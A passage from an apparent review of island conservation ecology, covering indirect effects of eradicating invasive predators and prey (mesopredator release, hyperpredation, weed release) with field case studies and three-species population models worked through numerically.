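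Goldwater, Perry and Clout (2012), in *Responses of house mice to the removal of mammalian predators and competitors*, put more emphasis on food. They studied a fenced sanctuary at Tawharanui, in northern New Zealand, where trapping in 2001 had caught no mice in the forest. By 2007, after managers had removed rats and other mammals, mice were abundant in the forest, and mice in the sanctuary were heavier than before. But mice can also feed more freely when they no longer fear rats, so the weight gain fits either explanation.

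Frightened mice are hard to detect, which makes this effect easy to miss in planning. Bridgman describes a Galápagos survey that caught no mice in four nights of trapping. Once the researchers began removing rats, they caught more and more mice, especially after 13 days. On Buck Island in the US Virgin Islands, nobody had detected mice until the rats were gone. Failing to trap mice on an island full of rats is therefore weak evidence that there are none. Clearing rats from a small area and continuing to trap there for a few weeks is a better test, though some of the mice caught may come from outside. *Interference competition between introduced black rats and endemic Galápagos rice rats* (Harris and Macdonald, 2007) reports that house mice moved into cleared plots on Santiago Island in the Galápagos.

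Detecting a species early can change the removal plan. On Surprise Island, a 24-hectare atoll island in New Caledonia, a team studied the food web from 2002 to 2005, before removing the rats, and found a previously unrecorded population of mice. According to Russell, managers modified the operation to deal with both species and eradicated both.

Sometimes the competitor is a species that nobody regards as a threat. On the Scottish island of Rum, researchers poisoned Norway rats during the breeding season of Manx shearwaters, using a poison chosen to reduce the risk to wood mice. Rat activity fell and wood mouse activity rose, but the shearwaters bred no better. *Unexpected involvement of a second rodent species makes impacts of introduced rats more difficult to detect* reports that breeding success was lower where either rodent was more active, and that rat activity alone predicted it poorly.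 This correlation does not prove that wood mice were eating eggs or chicks. Still, in Caut and colleagues' model, sparing the competitor should make its release stronger.

### Hyperpredation and the island fox

Whether hyperpredation makes a native population decline depends on how many predators the introduced prey sustains. Let *r* be the yearly growth rate of a native population without predators, and *a* the fraction of it that one predator kills in a year. *P* predators reduce the growth rate to *r* − *aP*, so the population declines if there are more than *r*/*a* predators. A seabird population that would grow by 5 percent a year without cats and loses 0.1 percent a year to each cat can tolerate 50 cats (again, invented numbers). If rabbits sustain 200 cats, the birds decline by about 15 percent a year. The decline slows little as the birds become scarcer, because the cats live on rabbits.

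Rabbits can withstand far more cats than seabirds can. Rabbits breed quickly, and because they evolved alongside mammalian predators, each cat tends to catch a smaller share of them. Franck Courchamp and colleagues modeled rabbits, cats and birds in 1999 and 2000, and argued that protecting the birds may require controlling the rabbits as well as the cats.

Macquarie Island may have lost its native parakeet this way. The bird survived alongside cats for decades but died out within about ten years of the arrival of rabbits. Russell considers hyperpredation the likely cause, though his evidence is mainly the timing.

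Removing the introduced prey should eventually help the native species, because the predators will decline. Until they do, the many remaining predators may eat more native animals because they have lost their main food. Cats on Macquarie Island turned to other animals when the virus made rabbits scarce. On Stewart Island in New Zealand, however, cats did not switch to forest birds when they lost their rodent prey, and cat numbers fell along with rat numbers.

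The risk was acute on the northern Channel Islands off California, where feral pigs allowed golden eagles to settle. The eagles ate piglets, but they also killed island foxes, a species about the size of a house cat. The ecologist Gary Roemer found the first evidence of eagles killing foxes in 1994, a year before he saw fox numbers start to fall, according to UC Santa Cruz. Fox populations on three islands had collapsed by 1999. As few as seven eagles could have caused the original decline on Santa Cruz Island, according to Collins, Latta and Roemer (2009), in *Does the Order of Invasive Species Removal Matter?*

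Removing the pigs first might have led the golden eagles to kill the remaining foxes. Collins and Latta (2009), in *Food habits of nesting golden eagles*, describe four emergency measures: relocating golden eagles, breeding foxes in captivity, reintroducing bald eagles and eradicating the pigs on Santa Cruz Island. Managers caught 44 golden eagles between 1999 and 2006. Toward the end of that period, they killed 5,036 pigs in about 15 months.

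One pair of golden eagles escaped capture and nested again after the pigs were gone. Foxes rose from 17.5 to 51.5 percent of the prey remains in the pair's nests by weight, and native birds from 3.4 to 48.5 percent. Collins and colleagues take this as support for a model that had predicted heavier predation on foxes if the pigs were removed before the eagles.

The percentages are weak evidence that the pair killed more foxes. If it had stopped eating pigs and caught no more foxes than before, foxes would still have made up more than half of the rest of its prey. The pair probably did kill more foxes, since it still had a chick to feed, but the number of foxes in the nest is more informative. The nest held 13, or about 5 percent of the estimated 264 foxes on the island in 2006. The island once had at least six nesting pairs, and six pairs feeding this way would have taken almost a third of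 the foxes in one season.

This is a rough extrapolation from one nest, and other changes could have contributed to the shift in diet. Fox numbers had nearly doubled since 2001, for example, although foxes were still scarce. The remedy may also have done harm. Bald eagle feathers found at fox carcasses on neighboring Santa Rosa Island suggest that the reintroduced birds kill foxes too.

### Native predators that lose their food

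Native predators on Macquarie Island ate rabbits, as cats did. The brown skua, a large gull-like seabird, had eaten rabbits for more than a century, and some skuas hunted in pairs to catch young rabbits escaping from burrows. In *Bottom-up effect of eradications*, Travers, Lea and colleagues (2020) used ten years of breeding surveys to study how skuas fared after the rabbits were gone.

According to the NESP Threatened Species Recovery Hub, an Australian research program, nest density fell from 7.14 per square kilometer before the eradication to 3.73 in the first three years after it, then rose slightly to 4.46 over the next four years. The average number of chicks per nest also fell, from 1.01 to as low as 0.38, with little sign of recovery. Multiplying density by breeding success gives about 7.2 chicks per square kilometer before the eradication and fewer than 2 at the lowest point.

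The researchers analyzed feathers from recently fledged chicks to see what the skuas were eating. The ratios of carbon and nitrogen isotopes in a feather depend on what the bird ate while growing it. After the rabbits disappeared, penguins became the main prey of nearly all the skuas. Nest numbers recovered fastest near penguin colonies. On the northern part of the central plateau, they fell to 45 percent of their earlier level and had not significantly recovered seven years later. This pattern supports loss of food as a cause, because the birds with the least alternative prey fared worst.

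At least 500 skuas also died from poison, mostly from eating the carcasses of poisoned animals. Removing the rabbits without poison would have avoided these deaths but still left the skuas without rabbits. Managers had scheduled the baiting for winter, when most skuas were away. When they found large numbers of poisoned birds, they released rabbit hemorrhagic disease virus, which killed about 90 percent of the rabbits before baiting of the whole island began. Staff also disposed of the carcasses they found.

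The researchers separated the two causes by modeling how far nest numbers would have fallen from loss of prey alone, then comparing that with the actual fall. Loss of prey explained the initial decline in three of the four survey areas. In the fourth, on the west coast, poisoning accounted for up to 95 percent of the decline. The Recovery Hub nevertheless says poisoning had a larger immediate impact than the loss of rabbits. Both accounts could be true if many of the dead birds were not nesting in the survey areas. But poisoned carcasses are a poor explanation for why surviving pairs were still raising so few chicks years later.

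Skuas were known to eat rabbits, so it was useful to ask before the eradication what they would eat once the rabbits were gone. Travers and colleagues point out that introduced prey often replaces native prey in a predator's diet rather than just adding to it. On Macquarie Island, cats and rats had greatly reduced the burrowing petrels that skuas could otherwise have hunted. Managers can feed the predators for a while if native prey will recover quickly, but otherwise they may need to reintroduce native prey to the island.

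Some of the decline may be a return to the skuas' natural numbers. The surveys began more than a century after rabbits arrived, so they cannot show whether rabbits had increased the skua population.

### Weeds that grazers were eating

Goats, pigs, sheep and rabbits eat weeds as well as native plants. Once the animals are gone, a fast-growing weed may cover the ground before slower native plants recover. Collins and colleagues list the spread of exotic plants among the known side effects of removing invasive species.

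Measurements of total plant growth can hide this problem. On the small Caribbean island of Redonda, managers removed goats and rats in 2017, and photographs from fixed points show that plant biomass had increased more than 20-fold by March 2019. *Population increase and changes in behavior and morphology in the Critically Endangered Redonda ground lizard* suggests that the new vegetation and the absence of rats helped the island's native lizard multiply.

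The 20-fold figure includes both native plants and weeds. If weeds made up 5 percent of the biomass at the start and all plants grew at the same rate, weeds would still make up 5 percent. If weeds instead grew 100-fold and native plants about 16-fold, the total would still increase 20-fold, but weeds would make up a quarter of it.

A fenced plot can give some warning of which weeds will spread after a removal. The fence that managers put up on Macquarie Island in 1975 showed how well a native herb could grow without rabbits, and a similar fence would show which weeds thrive without grazing. It has to stand for several growing seasons before the removal, and it won't reveal any weed whose seeds don't reach the plot.

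### Native predators that increase

Removing a pest can also release a native predator. Wekas are native to New Zealand, but people brought them to Taukihepa, an island off the south of the country, about a century ago. Ship rats there appear to have eaten weka eggs or chicks, and they competed with wekas for fruit and invertebrates. Wekas have become much more common since managers eradicated the rats in 2006. They eat the eggs and chicks of the tītī, or sooty shearwater, a burrow-nesting seabird whose chicks the Rakiura Māori harvest.

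Carpenter, Fletcher and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a native avian predator (weka; Gallirallus australis) and colony density*, monitored 126 tītī nests at five sites, three of which had wekas, during the 2024–25 breeding season. They looked into burrows with a camera on a flexible tube and watched the entrances with motion-triggered cameras. Breeding success ranged from 0.39 to 0.88 across the sites. Wekas made a negligible difference overall, but the estimate was very uncertain.

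Among the three sites with wekas, breeding success was above 0.8 at the two where people hunt them and only 0.39 at Parekiore, where nobody hunts them and the cameras recorded the most wekas. This is consistent with wekas doing serious harm only when they are abundant, but three sites are too few to rule out some other difference between them as the cause.

The cameras recorded wekas taking chicks from four monitored burrows and eggs from two, though the eggs may already have been abandoned. Many cameras failed, including 21 of the 58 at weka sites in the first part of the season, so the footage probably missed some attacks. The researchers counted a chick as fledged if it was alive about a week before chicks begin to leave their burrows, which may slightly overstate breeding success.

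The study also does not measure the effect of removing rats, because it compares places with and without wekas long after the rats had gone. An earlier study on Taukihepa found an average breeding success of 0.81 in 2003, when rats were still on the island, compared with 0.62 in the new study. But tītī breeding varies so much with ocean conditions that comparing two single years gives little evidence of the effect of rats.

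Colony size may explain why the overall effect was small. Tītī chicks are vulnerable to wekas for only about eight weeks, so wekas must live mostly on other food, and their numbers may not depend much on the number of chicks. If wekas take 100 chicks a year, a colony that produces 10,000 loses 1 percent, but one that produces 500 loses 20 percent. Carpenter and colleagues therefore warn that wekas could become a greater threat if fishing, harvesting or climate change reduces the colonies.

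Signs of this risk appeared before the rats were gone. Researchers in the early 2000s found that rats were keeping weka breeding success extremely low, and attributed 9.9 percent of tītī nest failures to wekas even then.

### The recovery of shore life on Hawadax Island

Some indirect effects are part of the recovery that managers want. Norway rats probably reached Hawadax Island, in Alaska's Aleutian chain, from a shipwreck in the 1780s. Rats on these islands prey on gulls and oystercatchers, which eat snails, limpets and other grazing animals on the rocky shore. With few birds, the grazers multiply and strip the rocks of seaweed. The rats therefore harm seaweed through a trophic cascade, although they don't eat it.

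Managers eradicated the rats in 2008. Kurle, Zilliacus and colleagues surveyed the shore before the eradication and again five and eleven years after it, and reported the results in *Indirect effects of invasive rat removal result in recovery of island rocky intertidal community structure* (2021).

| | 2008, before the eradication | 2013 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snails per square meter | 359.7 | 191.0 | 31.0 |
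| Limpets per square meter | 26.4 | 23.2 | 13.5 |
| Rock covered by fleshy seaweed | 25.5% | 26.1% | 38.0% |

Between 2008 and 2019, active gull nests increased from 5 to 19 and oystercatcher nests from 1 to 5. Counts along the shore rose about threefold for gulls and ninefold for oystercatchers. These increases are more reliable than the published densities, which are too low for the number of nests. Five oystercatcher nests imply at least ten adults, and at the published density of 0.009 birds per kilometer, ten adults would be spread over more than 1,000 kilometers of coast.

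The researchers had predicted these changes, which makes the evidence stronger than a before-and-after comparison alone. Surveys of other Aleutian islands from 2002 to 2004 had shown how shores with and without rats differed. Shore life alone was enough to correctly classify 83 percent of the islands with rats and 96 percent of those without them. The predicted decline in barnacles and tunicates (sea squirts and their relatives) did not occur on Hawadax.

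Kurle and colleagues did not track a rat-infested island over the same years, so something other than the eradication could have changed the shore. They considered a marine heatwave that began in 2013, but elsewhere in Alaska it was associated with a decrease in fleshy seaweed and an increase in mussels, the opposite of what happened on Hawadax.

The recovery was also slow. After five years the birds had clearly increased, but among the invertebrates only isopods had declined significantly, and fleshy seaweed had barely changed, so monitoring that ended in 2013 would have missed most of the effect.

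## Predicting the effect of removing a top predator with a three-species model

A list of the species linked to a pest shows which may respond to its removal, but not whether the protected species will benefit or suffer. When the pest is a top predator, ecologists have tried to predict the outcome with three-species models, usually of cats, rats and birds. The models give different results on whether removing cats can harm birds, largely because they represent different kinds of bird.

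### Early models of cats, rats and birds

In *Cats protecting birds* (1999), Franck Courchamp, Michel Langlais and George Sugihara modeled cats, rats and birds with one equation for each population. Cats eat rats and birds, while rats eat birds as well as seeds, leaves and invertebrates. Fan, Kuang and Feng summarize the results in *Cats protecting birds revisited* (2005). Either predator alone can drive the birds extinct. When both are present, all three species may coexist, the birds may die out while the predators survive, or the cats may eliminate the rats but not the birds. Sometimes the birds survive only because cats hold down the rats, so removing the cats would harm the birds.

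Fan and colleagues found these conclusions plausible but the equations faulty. In the 1999 model, the number of rats each cat eats depends on rats as a share of the island's rats and birds. Once the birds are gone, that share is 100 percent however few rats remain. A cat that can eat 200 rats a year would eat 200 whether the island had 300 rats or 30,000. The model also ignored the time predators lose by getting in one another's way, and it could not produce the repeated rises and falls in population that ecologists often see in disturbed ecosystems.

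Fan and colleagues divided each cat's time between searching for prey, handling the birds and rats it catches, and encounters with other cats. A cat that hunted only birds and met no other cats would catch *sB*/(1 + *shB*) birds a day, where *B* is the number of birds, *s* is the cat's searching efficiency and *h* is the fraction of a day it spends handling each catch. If *s* is 0.001 and *h* is 0.1 (invented numbers), the cat catches about 0.1 birds a day when there are 100 birds and 5 when there are 10,000, but never more than 10. Rats and other cats add terms to the denominator because they take up time the cat could have spent hunting birds.

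In the repaired model, removing the cats can still harm the birds. The researchers call mesopredator release severe if the rats then drive the birds extinct, and mild if the birds survive at a lower density. Solving the equations for one of their mild examples gives a bird density of 7.5 with cats and 3.8 without them, while rats increase almost sixfold.

Release is severe if the rats' death rate is below *b*₂(1 − *rσ*/*a*₁). Here *b*₂ is the growth that rats get from food other than birds, *r* is the birds' growth rate, *σ* measures how much rats interfere with one another, and *a*₁ is the rate at which they attack birds. In one example the limit is 1 × (1 − 1 × 0.5/0.8), or 0.375, and the rats' death rate is 0.15, so the birds die out. The condition holds when rats living on other food would kill the last few birds faster than those birds could breed. It has no terms for the cats because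 it describes the island after they are gone.

Removing cats does not always harm birds in this model, and in some simulations it helps them. Fan and colleagues advise dealing with the rats first, or with both predators together.

### Two conditions for harming the prey

Even in its simplified form, the repaired model has 16 parameters, more than most islands have data for. Takimoto and Nishijima's *A simple theory for the mesopredator release effect* reduces the number to nine. The theory treats the top predator's density as something that managers set, so only the mesopredator and the prey need equations.

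| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | Density of the top predator | 0.5, then 0 |
| *M*, *P* | Densities of the mesopredator and the shared prey | Calculated |
| r_M, r_P | How fast each population grows when it is small and free of the interactions in the model | 1 and 1 |
| K_M, K_P | Carrying capacity of each | 0.75 and 2 |
| α_M, α_P | Rate at which the top predator attacks each | 1 and 0.5 |
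| *a* | Rate at which the mesopredator attacks the prey | 1 |
| *b* | Growth that the mesopredator gains from each prey animal it eats | 0.1 |

The prey density changes at the rate

dP/dt = r_P P(1 − P/K_P) − α_P A P − a M P

and the mesopredator density at the rate

dM/dt = r_M M(1 − M/K_M) − α_M A M + a b M P.

The first term in each equation is growth, which slows as the population approaches its carrying capacity. The second is the number that the top predator kills. The last term is the number of prey that mesopredators kill, which is multiplied by *b* in the mesopredator's equation to give the resulting mesopredator growth.

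In the long run both densities settle where growth balances losses. Setting the two rates to zero gives

P = K_P(r_P − α_P A − aM)/r_P

M = K_M(r_M − α_M A + abP)/r_M.

Now suppose that managers reduce the top predator by a small amount, *x*. The prey's death rate falls by α_P*x*, which is the direct benefit. But the mesopredator increases by K_Mα_M*x*/r_M, and each unit of mesopredator density adds *a* to the prey's death rate. The prey lose out if the added deaths exceed the benefit, which happens when *a*K_Mα_M/r_M is greater than α_P. Rearranging gives the carrying-capacity condition:

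K_M > α_P r_M/(a α_M).

This shortcut ignores one feedback. As the prey become scarcer, mesopredators have less to eat and so increase a little less. Solving the two equations together includes it:

P = K_P[r_M(r_P − aK_M) + (aα_M K_M − α_P r_M)A] / (r_P r_M + a²bK_P K_M).

*A* appears only once, multiplied by (*a*α_MK_M − α_Pr_M). This difference is positive exactly when the carrying-capacity condition holds, and the prey then decline when the top predator does. The feedback enters only through *b* in the denominator, so it changes the size of the effect but not its direction.

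Removing the top predator reduces the prey population only if the island has enough food and space for mesopredators to become numerous. The amount required is lower if each mesopredator kills many prey, and higher if the top predator itself kills many prey or if mesopredators breed quickly. A top predator barely reduces a fast-breeding population, so removing it adds few mesopredators.

The formula applies only where both the mesopredator and the prey can survive, which adds a suppression condition:

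α_M/r_M > α_P/r_P.

Each side of the inequality is the top predator's attack rate on a species divided by the rate at which that species can replace its losses. The inequality therefore holds only if the top predator suppresses the mesopredator more strongly than the prey.

If the prey can survive alongside mesopredators at full carrying capacity, K_M must be below r_P/*a*. The carrying-capacity condition requires K_M to be above α_Pr_M/(*a*α_M). Both can hold only if α_Pr_M/α_M is less than r_P, which is the suppression condition rearranged.

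If K_M is above r_P/*a*, the prey die out unless a top predator suppresses the mesopredators. On their own, mesopredators die out when *A* reaches r_M/α_M and prey when it reaches r_P/α_P. The top predator can save the prey only if the first value is lower, so the suppression condition must hold here too. With K_M at 2 and the other values from the table, the prey survive only while *A* is between about 0.67 and 2. Even partial control of the top predator could therefore drive the prey extinct, if it reduces *A* below about 0.67.

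When the top predator suppresses the prey more strongly than the mesopredator, the danger is hyperpredation rather than mesopredator release. Takimoto and Nishijima conclude that the two effects are mutually exclusive.

Evidence from Sweden suggests that carrying capacity matters. After wolves and lynx declined, red foxes increased in the south and affected black grouse and mountain hares. No such effect appeared in the north, probably because the climate there supports fewer foxes.

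Extra food for the mesopredator can make removing the top predator better or worse for the shared prey. The food raises the mesopredator's carrying capacity, but if mesopredators spend their time eating it, they attack fewer of the shared prey. Takimoto and Nishijima suggest this as a reason why removing cats from Little Barrier Island in New Zealand harmed petrels only at high altitude.

### A worked example

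With the values in the table, the carrying-capacity threshold is 0.5 × 1/(1 × 1) = 0.5. K_M is 0.75, so the carrying-capacity condition holds. The suppression condition also holds, since α_M/r_M is 1 and α_P/r_P is 0.5. Removing the top predator should therefore reduce the prey population.

With *A* at 0.5, the equations become *P* = 1.5 − 2*M* and *M* = 0.375 + 0.075*P*, which give a mesopredator density of 0.42 and a prey density of 0.65. With *A* at 0, they become *P* = 2 − 2*M* and *M* = 0.75 + 0.075*P*. Mesopredator density rises to 0.78, and prey density falls by a third to 0.43.

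Lowering K_M alone to 0.25 puts it below the threshold. Removing the top predator still almost doubles the mesopredator, from 0.15 to 0.29, but the prey also rise, from 1.19 to 1.43, so mesopredator release occurs without a mesopredator release effect.

| | Top predator at 0.5 | Top predator removed, mesopredator held fixed | Top predator removed, mesopredator free to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesopredator, K_M = 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
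| Prey, K_M = 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.15 | 0.43 |
| Mesopredator, K_M = 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Prey, K_M = 0.25 | 1.19 | 1.69 | 1.43 |

The middle column shows the direct effect alone, a gain of 0.50 in both cases. The indirect effect is a loss of 0.72 when K_M is 0.75 and of 0.26 when it is 0.25. The total effects are therefore −0.22 and +0.24.

The proportional increase in the mesopredator predicts the effect on the prey poorly. It was about 85 percent in both cases, yet the prey declined in one and increased in the other. The effect depends on how many more mesopredators there are and how many prey each one kills.

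### Why a two-species model gets it wrong

A model of only the top predator and its prey gives the middle column of the table. When K_M is 0.75, it predicts that the prey will rise from 0.65 to 1.15, but they fall to 0.43. When K_M is 0.25, it correctly predicts a gain, but its figure of 0.50 is about twice the true one.

A two-species model cannot predict that removing the top predator will harm the prey, however accurately its parameters are measured. It gives the prey density as K_P(1 − α_P*A*/r_P), which always rises when *A* falls.

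A model that omits the mesopredators could still look right before the removal. As long as mesopredator numbers are steady, their effect on the prey looks the same as that of a poorer habitat. In the first example, a planner who knew nothing about the mesopredators could describe the prey as having a growth rate of 0.58 and a carrying capacity of 1.15, and the model would give the correct density of 0.65 with the top predator present. It would fail only once the top predator was gone and the mesopredators began to increase.

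### Birds that live for decades

These models all treat the shared prey as identical individuals. Russell, Lecomte and colleagues (2009), in *Intraguild predation and mesopredator release effect on long-lived prey*, argue that this is wrong for seabirds. Long-lived seabirds lay few eggs, and their populations depend mostly on adults surviving to breed again. Cats therefore do far more harm than rats, because cats kill adults while rats mostly take eggs and chicks.

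The model follows a medium-sized petrel from fledgling to adulthood, including five years at sea, where neither predator can reach it. The breeding and survival figures come mainly from the Hawaiian dark-rumped petrel. Each year, 90 percent of adults breed, and each pair produces one egg. Without predators, 34 percent of fledglings die, as do 20 percent of young birds in each year at sea and 7 percent of adults each year.

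With these figures, losing an adult reduces the population much more than losing a chick. A thousand adults produce 450 young a year, of which about 97 eventually become adults, while 70 of the existing adults die, leaving a surplus of about 27 adults. Cats could cancel this surplus by killing 27 adults a year, but rats would have to kill about 126 chicks. Even if rats killed every chick, the number of adults would fall by only 7 percent a year.

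Field research on shearwaters in the Chafarinas Islands, off Morocco, supports the same reasoning. *Buying Years to Extinction* concludes that reducing rats there would do little for shearwater population growth while adult mortality, including deaths on fishing lines, remains high.

Russell and colleagues took the kill rates mostly from studies of predator diets. The table lists the most of each food that one predator could kill or eat in a year if it had no other food.

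| | Adult birds | Fledglings | Rats | Other food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cat | 70 | 22 | 244 | 150 skinks |
| One rat | None | 8 | — | 300 units of vegetation |

The number of prey a cat kills depends on how common each food is. If adult birds make up a tenth of the food available to a cat, it kills 7 of them a year. The cat population can grow at a rate of about 0.25 a year (25 percent) when cats are scarce, while the rat population can grow at a rate of 4 a year.

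In the simulations, rats alone reduced the seabird population over about 50 years, after which it stabilized. Cats drove the birds extinct within about 50 years, whether or not rats were present. The researchers then simulated cat control, starting 40 years after the cats arrived. Removing 20 percent of the cats a year did not save the birds, because the cats bred fast enough to replace the losses. Removing 80 percent a year eradicated the cats and saved the birds, even with rats still on the island, though recovery took about 500 years.

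Rats increased strongly after the cat eradication only when they had ten times as much other food. Even then, the birds recovered about as quickly as on an island where food was scarce and rats increased little. Changing the parameters by 10 percent in either direction did not alter these results.

In *Conservation of Endangered Endemic Seabirds Within a Multi-Predator Context*, Dumont, Russell and colleagues (2010) analyzed a similar model for Barau's petrel, which breeds only on Réunion in the Indian Ocean. In the model, the birds died out within a century of the cats' arrival, or after about 150 years if predators could reach them for only half of each year. Removing cats at a rate of 0.23 a year postponed extinction by about eight centuries. A rate of 0.25 matched the cats' growth rate, so the cats disappeared and the petrels recovered. Controlling rats made little difference while cats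 remained.

### How far the objection holds

The argument about adult survival is strong, but the simulations probably understate the harm rats do. The model assumes that rats eat each food in proportion to its abundance, so each rat eats fewer chicks when there is more vegetation. With 10,000 fledglings and the smaller food supply, the equations allow about 1,600 rats, which kill about 1,150 fledglings a year. With ten times as much vegetation, the equations allow about 4,600 rats, which kill only about 360.

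That assumption largely explains why the increase in rats barely slowed the birds' recovery. In Takimoto and Nishijima's model, by contrast, a mesopredator attacks the shared prey at the same rate however much other food it has, so a larger carrying capacity always harms the prey. Real rats probably fall between these two assumptions. Russell and colleagues acknowledge that introduced rats often prefer birds to vegetation but expect that adding such preferences would change little, though they did not test this in the 2009 model.

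The same assumption affects Dumont and colleagues' test for whether rats alone can drive a seabird extinct. The test predicts extinction if the number of new adults that an adult would produce over its lifetime without predators is below 1 plus the ratio of two of the rats' feeding rates (8 fledglings to 300 units of vegetation). That limit is about 1.03, and the petrel figures give about 1.39 new adults, well above it. A rat would have to be able to kill about 117 fledglings a year, rather than 8, to raise the limit to 1.39. But if rats actively sought out chicks, the limit would be higher than the formula gives, and Dumont and colleagues stress the importance of estimating predation rates well.

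The model may also exaggerate the harm from cats. On Macquarie Island, cats were still killing large numbers of seabirds about 150 years after they arrived. A model in which cats eliminate petrels within 50 years leaves out something that helped those birds survive, perhaps nest sites that cats could not reach.

A rough check with the suppression condition gives the same conclusion about petrels without modeling each age separately. When rats and adult petrels are equally common, cats in Russell and colleagues' model kill 244 rats for every 70 petrels. Dividing these numbers by the species' growth rates, 4 for rats and 0.03 for petrels, gives 61 and about 2,300. Cats therefore suppress petrels almost 40 times as strongly as they suppress rats, whereas the mesopredator release effect requires them to suppress rats more strongly.

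The objection fails for prey that rats can kill at any age. Storm petrels are so small that rats take adults as well as chicks, so removing cats does not free the adults from predation. The objection is also weaker for birds that breed quickly and die young, such as small forest songbirds. If half of adult songbirds died each year (an invented figure), a population that lost every chick would halve in a year, whereas the petrels would lose 7 percent. Russell and colleagues leave these species to further research and say that the earlier models suit them better.

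Birds that cats seldom catch are probably at risk too. Removing cats brings these birds little direct benefit, so a modest increase in rats could outweigh it. With the same growth rates, the suppression condition would hold for a petrel species only if a cat killed fewer than about two petrels for every 244 rats when petrels and rats were equally common. A species that nests in crevices too narrow for cats but wide enough for rats might meet this condition.

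Removing cats can help the birds without being enough for them to recover. Petrels with the survival figures above would keep declining if rats killed more than about 28 percent of their chicks, though more slowly than they did with cats.

### What a manager has to measure

Multiplying both sides of the carrying-capacity condition by the current density of the top predator turns it into a comparison that a manager can try to make. The prey will decline if

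In a model with a top predator, a mesopredator and prey that both eat, removing the top predator raises the prey's death rate if the added deaths from mesopredators exceed the deaths the top predator was causing. If mesopredators rise to carrying capacity after the removal and kill prey in proportion to their abundance, the added death rate is the prey death rate from mesopredators at carrying capacity multiplied by the fraction by which the top predator had held them below it.

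In the worked example, this is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, which is greater than 0.25, so the prey decline. When K_M is 0.25, it is 0.125, which is less than 0.25, so the prey increase.

The death rate caused by the top predator is the easiest to estimate, because the predator is still present. The other two quantities depend on how many mesopredators the island would have without it, which nobody has observed. A manager could use figures from a similar island without cats, or clear cats from a fenced area and monitor the rats. The suppression condition also requires growth rates for both the prey and the mesopredator.

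Russell and colleagues' model requires the birds' survival at each age, the proportion of adults that breed and how many of each type of prey one predator kills. The kill rates are hard to obtain. Dumont and colleagues explain that field studies usually measure the percentage by which predators reduce survival or breeding success. Converting that percentage into kills per predator requires knowing how many predators and prey there are, so researchers often estimate kills from diet instead.

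Plein, O'Brien and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling total predation to avoid perverse outcomes from cat control*, show how to predict the effect of removing a top predator when data are scarce. They studied red-tailed tropicbirds on Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean, where a cat eradication program was under way and managers worried that rats would increase. By their formula, a cat of average weight needs about 1,880 kilojoules of energy a day. If 38 percent of that comes from adult tropicbirds, and one bird provides 7,630 kilojoules, the cat eats an adult about every 11 days, which adds up to 11 or 12 in a breeding season.

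The researchers made similar calculations for hatchlings and eggs, then compared the number of adults lost in a season with the number of young that would survive to replace them. The tropicbird population could withstand at most 21 cats with no rats, or 1,607 rats with no cats, so one cat did as much harm as about 77 rats. Removing ten cats would help the birds as long as fewer than about 770 rats took their place.

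With this limit, a manager does not need to predict how much rats will increase, which is the hardest part of the problem. The manager can count rats as the cats disappear and start controlling them if they approach the limit. But the limit is very uncertain. The 95 percent range is 30 to 174 for rats per cat, and 103 to 5,910 for the number of rats that the birds can withstand without cats.

The diet figures are also weak. The 38 percent figure is the share of all birds in the diet of Galápagos cats, but Plein and colleagues apply it in full to adult tropicbirds and again to hatchlings, so the cats in their model get about three-quarters of their energy from tropicbirds for much of the season. Splitting the 38 percent evenly between adults and hatchlings would halve the exchange rate, to about 38 rats per cat. The researchers found no estimate of the share of eggs in the rats' diet, so they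 assumed one. A cautious manager would use the low end of the range and check what cats and rats eat on the island being managed.

### What the models leave out

The models of Takimoto and Nishijima and of Russell and colleagues both leave out the mesopredator's fear of the top predator. They therefore cannot show harm to chicks that begins before rat numbers rise, as may have happened on Ascension Island. Russell and colleagues expect changes in behavior to matter less than changes in numbers, but their model cannot test this. Neither model includes predators arriving from elsewhere, which could undo local control around a seabird colony.

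Takimoto and Nishijima's two conditions also describe the densities at which populations eventually settle, not how long they take to get there. Petrels may take centuries to recover, while rats can reach their new density within a few years. A manager who compared petrel numbers five years after a removal with the predicted long-term density could easily misjudge the outcome.

A larger omission is every species outside the three. On Macquarie Island, a model of cats, rats and petrels could have predicted how the petrels would fare but not the damage to the vegetation, because it would not include rabbits, plants or the virus. Takimoto and Nishijima warn that their model may overstate mesopredator release in a complex community, where other species weaken the links among the three. Other species can also add risks. In the simulated food webs of *Deleting species from model food webs*, the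 prey of a deleted predator were twice as likely as an average species to go extinct, probably because the predator had been suppressing their stronger competitors.

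## Field evidence on mesopredator release

In the three-species models, removing a top predator can help or harm the prey, depending on quantities that few people have measured in the wild. The closest thing to a full field test comes from Little Barrier Island in northern New Zealand. Conservation staff removed the cats and, 24 years later, the rats, and biologists recorded how many petrel chicks survived before, between and after the removals.

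### Cook's petrels on Little Barrier Island

Little Barrier Island (Hauturu) is a steep, forested volcano of about 3,000 hectares. Pacific rats probably came with early Māori settlers, and cats arrived around 1867. Staff had killed the last cats by 1980, and the Department of Conservation killed the rats in winter 2004 with poison bait dropped from helicopters. The island has by far the largest colony of Cook's petrel, a seabird that weighs about 190 grams and lays one egg a season in a forest burrow.

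In 2007 Matt Rayner of the University of Auckland and his colleagues compared breeding success in the three periods. Fledglings came from 32 percent of burrows when both cats and rats were on the island, 9 percent after the cats were gone, and 59 percent after the rats were gone too, according to the NZ Herald.

Imber, West and Cooper (2003), in *Cook's petrel (Pterodroma cookii)*, give counts for individual seasons before the rat eradication. On a ridge about 700 meters up, they dug a shaft down to each nest chamber and covered the shaft with a flat rock so they could look in without destroying the burrow.

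| Breeding season | Cats | Burrows | Burrows that produced a fledgling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–72 | Present | 43 | 40% |
| 1972–73 | Present | 42 | 40% |
| 1973–74 | Present | 42 | 26% |
| 1974–75 | Present | 42 | 29% |
| 1976–77 | Present | 41 | 27% |
| 1978–79 | Eradication under way | 40 | 35% |
| 1981–82 | Gone | 39 | 31% |
| 1984–85 | Gone | 40 | Under 22% |
| 1997 and 2000 | Gone | 21 | Under 5% |
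| 2000–01 | Gone | 50 | Under 18% |
| 2002–03 | Gone | 55 | Under 9% |

The later figures are upper limits because some chicks probably died after the last visit. In 2001, for example, 12 of the 50 burrows had a living chick on January 27, and rats killed three of them in the next two weeks. That left chicks in nine burrows, or 18 percent, about six weeks before most would fledge.

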